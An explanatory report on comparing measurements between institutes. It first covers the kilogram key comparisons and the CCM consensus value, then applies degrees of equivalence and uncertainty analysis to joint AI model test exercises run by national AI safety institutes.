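Yet the two most precise institutes, NRC and PTB, disagreed in the first two rounds. They had already differed by 41 µg in the data that physicists used in 2017 to fix the Planck constant. In the 2021 round, NRC had 44% of the weight and PTB had 27%, and Stock and colleagues called it "problematic" that two discrepant results dominated the reference value. NRC and PTB contributed 7.7 of that round's chi-squared sum of 8.9. The other seven institutes added little to the sum because their uncertainties were larger, but each raised the limit that the sum had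 to stay below. If only NRC and PTB had been tested, they would have failed, with a sum of 7.7 against a limit of 3.8.

PTB later found part of the cause. It measures the surface layers on its silicon spheres with X-ray fluorescence, and its fitting procedure had overestimated the background, which made it underestimate the oxygen. The corrected analysis added about 14 µg to the calculated mass of the layers, and a related change to the volume added 1 µg. According to the 2024 report by Stock and colleagues, the same fault had affected PTB's results in 2019 and 2021. The gap between NRC and PTB narrowed by 22 µg between the second and third rounds, and about 15 µg of that came from this correction.

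The published deviations also depend on which standards stayed in the comparison. In 2024 the results from NIM's two standards differed by 195 µg. NIM checked its work and found no errors, and nobody could identify a clear cause. NIM agreed to withdraw one of the standards, on the hypothesis that its mass had changed after NIM weighed it in the joule balance. NIM's deviation of −21.5 ± 57.2 µg comes from the other standard alone.

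### The consensus value

Institutes with these experiments do not yet use them to calibrate their customers' weights. In 2017 the results for the Planck constant failed the chi-squared test. Stock, Davidson and Fang (2022), in *Dissemination of the Kilogram Following Its Redefinition*, say that national kilograms could have differed by up to 70 µg if each institute had relied on its own experiment. CCM therefore asked institutes to take the kilogram from a shared "consensus value" until the scatter is compatible with the individual uncertainties, a request reprinted in *Update from CCM WG-M* (Stock, 2021).

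To form the consensus value, CCM takes the unweighted mean of the reference values from the last three comparisons. For the first two calculations it filled the gaps with BIPM's 2014 calibrations against the IPK and a trial comparison from 2016. BIPM links the rounds through its platinum-iridium working standards, three of which it uses only once every five years. CCM expresses the result as a new mass for the IPK:

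| In force from | Mass of the IPK | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | 1 kg | 10 µg |
| 1 February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 µg | 20 µg |

Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, give the mean of the three reference values as −14.9 µg, about 8 µg below the 2023 consensus value. The latest consensus value differs slightly from this mean because CCM limited the change to 5 µg, which it can do so that the mass scale doesn't follow every improvement in the experiments.

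The limit happened to offset PTB's error. Stock and Davidson used the original reference values for 2019 and 2021. If PTB's results in those rounds were also 15 µg too low, the corrected reference values would be about −14 and −11 µg, and the mean of all three would be −12 µg.

CCM chose the uncertainty of 20 µg as typical of a mature experiment rather than calculating it from the data, which give the mean a standard uncertainty of only 4.7 µg. CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) adds that 20 µg is large enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement. If NRC and PTB had each stated a standard uncertainty of 20 µg in 2021, the expanded uncertainty of their difference would have been 57 µg, more than the 50 µg between their results.

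According to slides from BIPM, an institute calibrating a customer's weight must combine the 20 µg uncertainty with the instability of its own mass standards. BIPM's calibration uncertainty for a platinum-iridium kilogram is now 21 µg. NRC's 2024 result had a standard uncertainty of 12 µg, but NRC cannot pass that accuracy on to its customers.

### What the deviations led to

No institute has had to correct its mass scale by its own published deviation. In *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), the CCM asks every institute to lower the value of its national prototype by 5 µg from the 2023 level, or by 12 µg if it still uses the old value of the IPK. This applies equally to NRC, whose result was above the reference value, to PTB, whose result was below it, and to institutes that have no experiment.

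The deviations did not lead institutes to claim larger uncertainties either. Institutes with the smallest uncertainties did raise the uncertainties in their CMCs, in 2019 to allow for the 10 µg and in 2021 for the 20 µg, but they did so because of how the CCM disseminates the kilogram. The changes of 2023 and 2026 required no further increase. Even PTB's deviation of 31 µg in 2021 was smaller than the consensus value's expanded uncertainty of 40 µg.

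For now, a deviation in this series is not evidence for or against a CMC, because a customer's calibration doesn't depend on the institute's own experiment. This would change once institutes were free to use their own realisations.

The disagreement led the committee to approve a recommendation for research in 2023, CCM's *To address lack of agreement between current realisations of the kilogram* (2023). The draft in Davidson (2023), *Report from the CCM Task Group on the Phases for the Dissemination*, asks institutes with an experiment to investigate the disagreement directly, without naming any. Davidson also notes that uncertainties were improving but agreement was not getting significantly better. PTB's correction is the kind of finding CCM wanted, although Stock and colleagues don't say that the recommendation led to it.

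The deviations could also affect when use of the consensus value ends. To end its use, the CCM requires at least five experiments that are consistent with the reference value and stable over two consecutive rounds, with standard uncertainties of 40 µg or less. At least three must have uncertainties of 20 µg or less, and the five must include both methods. The latest reference value must also be within 5 µg of the consensus value, which it is.

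In 2024 only NRC, NIST and PTB had uncertainties of 20 µg or less, so all three would have to count as consistent. With k = 2, NRC's deviation exceeds its expanded uncertainty by 0.4 µg. CCM's criteria do not specify how to judge consistency, so this excess could either be ignored or be treated as grounds for keeping the consensus value in use worldwide. PTB raises a similar question, because its result was consistent with the reference value in 2024 but not in 2021.

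### Four readings of the same results

The 2024 results for the four institutes below show how far the readings can differ. The last two columns, En and the Canadian measure of agreement (QDE), are calculated from the published deviations.

| Institute | Deviation (µg) | Expanded uncertainty (µg) | Size of En | QDE (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | −4.3 | 23.6 | 0.18 | 25 |
| PTB | −7.8 | 24.1 | 0.32 | 28 |
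| NRC | +20.2 | 19.8 | 1.02 | 36 |
| METAS (Switzerland) | −40.4 | 107.5 | 0.38 | 130 |

If En is treated as a test, NRC fails and the other nine participants pass, including METAS, whose deviation was twice as large. With ten participants, one narrow failure is weak evidence of a fault. The 2021 results better support using En as a test, because PTB failed with an En of 1.28 and had in fact made an error.

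However, NRC also failed in 2021, with an En of 1.14, partly because of PTB's result. If that result had been 15 µg higher, the reference value would have risen by 4 µg and NRC's deviation would have fallen to about 15 µg, inside its expanded uncertainty of 16.7 µg. The test showed that something was wrong but not which result was responsible. A pilot who followed Procedure A would not have investigated, because the set as a whole passed the consistency check.

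Steele and colleagues, who worked at NRC, wanted to tell customers how closely the institutes agree. By that measure NRC looks good in 2024, since only NIST and PTB have a smaller QDE. METAS has the largest of the four because its experiment is much less precise. The QDE between NRC and PTB was 65 µg in 2019, 80 µg in 2021 and 58 µg in 2024. Whether 58 µg is close enough is a separate decision, and CCM has in effect made one by keeping the consensus value.

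Comparing the institutes in pairs gives a third answer. If the errors are independent, all 45 pairs agree in 2024, so the institute that fails against the reference value agrees with every other participant. In 2021, 35 of the 36 pairs agree, and the exception is NRC and PTB. Toman and Elster's largest group would then have eight members, but it could leave out either NRC or PTB. The group without PTB is more consistent, with a chi-squared sum of 2.3 against 3.7, and PTB was the institute that later found a fault. A pilot in 2021 could not have known about that fault, and a fault at PTB doesn't rule out another at NRC.

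The results are only approximately independent. CMS/ITRI, the institute from Chinese Taipei, used a sphere whose core volume, molar mass and lattice parameter (the spacing of its atoms) are traceable to PTB, so the two institutes' results could agree even if both were wrong. The pilot left CMS/ITRI out of the reference value because Chinese Taipei is not a member state of BIPM, not because of its traceability to PTB.

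In a statistical model without laboratory effects, NRC's deviation of +20.2 µg is a chance error. Adding dark uncertainty to each round separately changes little. DerSimonian and Laird's formula gives a dark uncertainty of zero for 2019 and 2024 and about 8 µg for 2021. The 2021 value widens NRC's interval for that round enough to include zero, but PTB's still narrowly excludes it. In the first two rounds, NIST instead included about 24 µg of dark uncertainty in its own uncertainty budget. After an investigation, it cut this to about 9 µg for 2024.

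NRC was 15 to 20 µg above the reference value in all three rounds, so the rounds together are more informative than any one of them. With 15 µg added to PTB's first two results, the differences between NRC and PTB are about 21, 35 and 28 µg, with a mean of 28 µg. If the errors were independent from round to round, the expanded uncertainty of that mean would be about 21 µg, and the two institutes would still have a real difference to explain. If the errors were the same in every round, the expanded uncertainty would be about 36 µg, and the difference could still be due to errors that both institutes have already allowed for.

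Repeated realisations at one institute are only partly independent. In each round PTB remeasured only the volume and surface layers of its spheres, so an error in the lattice parameter would have stayed the same. NRC's 2024 result combines two realisations, made before and after it replaced a laser and repaired its resistance standard, but both used the same balance.

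## Comparing AI test results from different institutes

Several governments now have institutes that test AI models, and since 2024 some of these institutes have run the same tests on the same model and compared their scores. Ten institutes, from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025), the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator.

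The network has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked for a later one and found none. The institutes ran these exercises mainly to improve their methods and treated the scores as secondary. But in the first exercise, three institutes published separate scores for one model, which is enough to calculate degrees of equivalence.

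### One model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two public tests, GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions the text doesn't answer.

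On GSM8K, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%. All three had given it eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The institutes then shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to the software that extracts the final answer from the model's text and to limits on that text's length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The UK, Singapore and US institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0. The UK gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt, and the model scored 82.7.

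The UK and the US also gave a "±" figure for each score, without defining it. The figures match the standard uncertainty of a simple pass rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions (1,319 for GSM8K and 11,873 for SQuAD2.0). They therefore seem to cover only the chance variation in which questions are in the test. The table uses the same formula for all three institutes, with k = 2, and assumes their results are independent. The formula is approximate for SQuAD2.0 because that test gives partial credit.

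| Test | Pair | Difference (points) | Expanded uncertainty | Size of En |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before the correction | US and Singapore | 6.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K, after the correction | US and Singapore | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K | US and UK | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| SQuAD2.0 | US and Singapore | 5.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| SQuAD2.0 | US and UK | 9.4 | 1.1 | 8.8 |

The scores in the second row agree closely, but Singapore reached its score after seeing the others. In a key comparison, the pilot asks an institute to check an odd result without revealing the size or sign of the discrepancy, so that the institute can't adjust its result towards the others. Sharing logs was a sensible way to learn, and the network also published Singapore's original score. But the final agreement is weak evidence that the three institutes would agree on a new test.

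The third row is borderline, but the results probably disagree. The institutes used the same questions, so their results are correlated and the true uncertainty of the difference is below 1.6 points. The disagreement may be due to the UK using its own eight worked examples, while the other two institutes shared a set.

The SQuAD2.0 scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the stated uncertainties. A metrologist would call most of this spread dark uncertainty, but its source is known, because the institutes chose different prompts. The average of the three scores, 77.8, combines three prompting styles, so it doesn't estimate any quantity that the institutes had agreed to measure.

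### The two exercises of 2025

In the second exercise, Singapore tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered harms such as privacy violations and violent crime. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts with the same settings but slightly different inference environments (the hardware and software on which a model runs). Three trial runs in English and two in Japanese seemed consistent enough for the exercise to use a single run per language.

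The scores depended heavily on the scorer. A third AI model and human annotators both judged whether each response was acceptable. They disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. For 400 Japanese responses from one model, the humans found 81 unacceptable and the AI judge found 41, so the model's score was 80% or 90% depending on the scorer. This 10-point difference is larger than the expanded uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which is only about 4 points with 400 prompts.

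The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Nine members took part, not including the United States. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by the UK on cybersecurity.

The first strand had 156 tasks per language. At a pass rate of 46%, the average for the better of the two models, the expanded uncertainty is about 8 percentage points for each language. Two AI judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The English pass rate for one model is 57% in Canada's part of the report and 60% in France's. The two teams may have handled tasks that annotators couldn't assess in different ways.

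In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the same two open models on 40 hacking challenges from the Cybench test and 79 from Intercode, with ten attempts at each. They first ran baseline tests to check that their set-ups matched, and then each institute varied different settings. One model's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5% to 62.0% when the prompt included extra reasoning instructions. But changing the prompt had no significant effect in the overall statistical analysis, and Seah and colleagues warn that the intervals remained wide even with ten attempts per task.

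That analysis pooled the runs in a hierarchical Bayesian model, broadly similar to the random-effects models used in metrology. The best-fitting version had terms for the token limit, tools, prompts and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), but none for the institute, so it couldn't show a laboratory effect. If one institute had run every variation of a setting, a fault in that institute's set-up could have looked like an effect of the setting.

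Not every institute that took part in an exercise ran a model. Adan and colleagues classified each institute's role in the three exercises and found that the leading institutes ran the models in all of them. Australia ran independent tests in both 2025 exercises, and France and South Korea ran variations of the agent tests. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any of the three. They translated prompts, annotated responses and helped with the analysis, and Kenya also wrote new tasks on fraud.

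Singapore and South Korea also jointly tested whether agents leak data in 12 realistic tasks, according to Singapore AISI, but the aim was to learn about the agents, not to compare the two institutes. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes work that comes closer to a comparison. Researchers reran models on tasks from HELM, a public leaderboard, and converted both sets of scores to one format. Most of the new scores matched the official ones, and the researchers looked for the cause where they didn't.

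### Guidance on uncertainty

Official advice on uncertainty is recent and mostly covers tests run by a single evaluator. In February 2026 the network's members agreed that uncertainty estimates are "critical for statistical validity", according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The network's first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It recommends that evaluators report standard errors or intervals, run several trials of each item, use the same scoring rules for every model, and record the model's version and provider.

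NAAIMES left the interpretation of results out of scope, so its guidance gives no rule for comparing two institutes' intervals. The guidance recommends checking early results from a small exploratory set, perhaps two to five items, against the developer's published scores. A set that small can reveal only gross faults. The check could also create false agreement, because an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when a score differs from the published one will tend to correct the errors that cause disagreement and miss the others.

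In 2026, NIST also published a technical report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues on statistical models for AI evaluation (cited in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, 2026). The network's next guidance will focus on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Nobody seems to have proposed a full equivalent of key comparisons for AI tests. Perhaps the closest is *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024), which calls for a discipline of "model metrology" whose specialists would replicate and analyse evaluations and turn the results into shared theory. It does not propose a protocol for comparing institutes or a way to express how closely they agree.

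### Two institutes and 500 tasks

An invented example shows what degrees of equivalence could add. Institutes P and Q give the same model the same 500 tasks, with one attempt at each. P finds a success rate of 62% (310 tasks) and Q finds 68% (340 tasks). The binomial formula gives standard uncertainties of 2.2 percentage points for P and 2.1 for Q.

If the two results were independent, the difference of 6.0 points would have an expanded uncertainty of 6.0 points. En would be almost exactly 1, and the institutes would only just agree.

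But the results are not independent, because a task that is hard for the model at P is probably also hard at Q. Suppose the correlation between the outcomes at P and Q is 0.6. The covariance term then reduces the expanded uncertainty of the difference to 3.8 points, En rises to 1.6, and the two results clearly disagree.

Counting tasks helps show why. With a correlation of 0.6, the model succeeds on about 279 tasks at both institutes and fails on about 129 at both. The difference comes entirely from the other 92 tasks, of which the model succeeds on 61 only at Q and on 31 only at P. A split that uneven is unlikely to be due to chance.

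| Correlation | Tasks with different outcomes | Expanded uncertainty of the difference (points) | Size of En |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 228 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 160 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 92 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.88 (the highest possible) | 30 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The scores of 62% and 68% are the same in every row, so a reader who sees only the scores and their separate uncertainties can't tell which row applies. P and Q would have to publish the outcome of each task, or at least how many tasks had different outcomes. If the tasks were confidential, they could identify them by number without revealing their content.

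Repeating the tasks would help two institutes learn whether they test alike far more than it would improve either one's own estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks. If their outcomes differ only because of a steady gap between them and randomness between attempts, ten attempts per task would cut the expanded uncertainty of the difference from 3.8 to about 1.2 points. P's own expanded uncertainty would fall only from 4.3 to about 3.5 points, because most of it comes from which 500 tasks were chosen. Reducing it much further would require more tasks.

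### What carries over from metrology

P and Q could publish the difference with its uncertainty, as metrologists do for a pair of national standards. This would be more useful than saying the scores were "broadly consistent", because a regulator could see that the two institutes differ by about 2 to 10 points. Such a gap might not matter for a general comparison of models, but it would if a rule took effect at a score of 65%.

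A reference value adds no information when there are only two institutes. The mean of P's and Q's scores is 65%, and each score differs from it by 3.0 points with an expanded uncertainty of 1.9 points, which gives the same En as before. With three institutes, as in the 2024 exercise, a table of all three pairs would be short, and clearer than deviations from an average of different prompting styles.

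The institutes would have to state what their tests have in common, as pilot laboratories do for standards with a common calibration. Besides the tasks, they may share software, an AI judge or a prompt. An error from any of these can cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but both scores still contain it.

They could also report an inconclusive result when a comparison can't settle the question. If a regulator wants to know whether two institutes agree to within 3 points, one attempt at each of 500 tasks is too few. The expanded uncertainty of the difference is 3.8 points even with a correlation of 0.6, so identical scores would not show agreement to within 3 points.

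### Where the analogy fails

The most basic difference is that AI tests have no shared unit. A litre is the same quantity whether an institute weighs water or measures a vessel's dimensions, so participants in a volume comparison can use their own methods. A success rate applies only to the tasks it was measured on, so 62% on one set of tasks has no fixed equivalent on another. Even where a conversion exists, evaluators don't always report the same thing. For example, IBM Research describes per-token, per-word and per-byte scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

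When there is no unit, the procedure has to define the quantity. Rockwell hardness, for example, depends on the prescribed load and tip shape, so institutes must agree on those before they can compare results. P and Q would also have to agree on the prompt, the number of attempts, the time or token limit and the scoring rule. Otherwise a difference of 6 points could mean that one of them made a mistake, or that they correctly measured two different things, as in the SQuAD2.0 tests.

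Fixing the procedure isn't always desirable, though. NAAIMES wants evaluators to score outputs in the same way but lets them vary the prompt when the aim is to find the best a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Two institutes with that aim are both estimating an upper limit, and the one with the higher score has probably come closer to it. An average of the two would be too low. A laboratory effect in this kind of test is largely a difference in skill, which lowers the score of the less skilled institute.

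Independent results are also harder to get in AI testing. The kilogram comparisons include Kibble balances and silicon spheres, which have different sources of error, so agreement between them is good evidence that both are right. AI institutes that use the same tasks, software and judge are repeating one method. The more they standardise to make their scores comparable, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the scores are right, since institutes following the same instructions can make the same errors.

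The object being measured can also change. An open model is better than a steel vessel in one way, because every institute can have an identical copy that doesn't drift or get held up in customs for months. But the copies may behave differently. According to NAAIMES, a provider may use a compressed version of a model or configure it badly, and the output can vary even at a temperature of zero. A closed model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can update it between P's test and Q's.

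An AI institute could check for drift by running a fixed set of control tasks before, during and after an exercise, as pilot institutes do with a travelling object. If the score on these tasks moved by 4 points, the other institutes could add that drift to the uncertainty or treat differences of less than 4 points as inconclusive. Unlike a travelling steel vessel, the control tasks would have to stay secret, because a developer could train on them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), includes test sets that could contaminate training data among the things evaluators should consider withholding.

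A consensus among institutes can contain an error that they all share. This can happen in metrology too, but it happens more easily in AI testing because institutes can copy whole tests. In one Intercode task, the prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues found that this directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every institute that used that version would have the same fault in its score, so comparing the scores would not reveal it.

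A shared judge could cause a much larger error. Suppose ten institutes tested the model from the Japanese example using the same lenient AI judge. They might all report scores very close to a reference value of 90%, even though human annotators would have given the model 80%. Only an institute that scored the responses another way could expose the problem, and its result would be the outlier.
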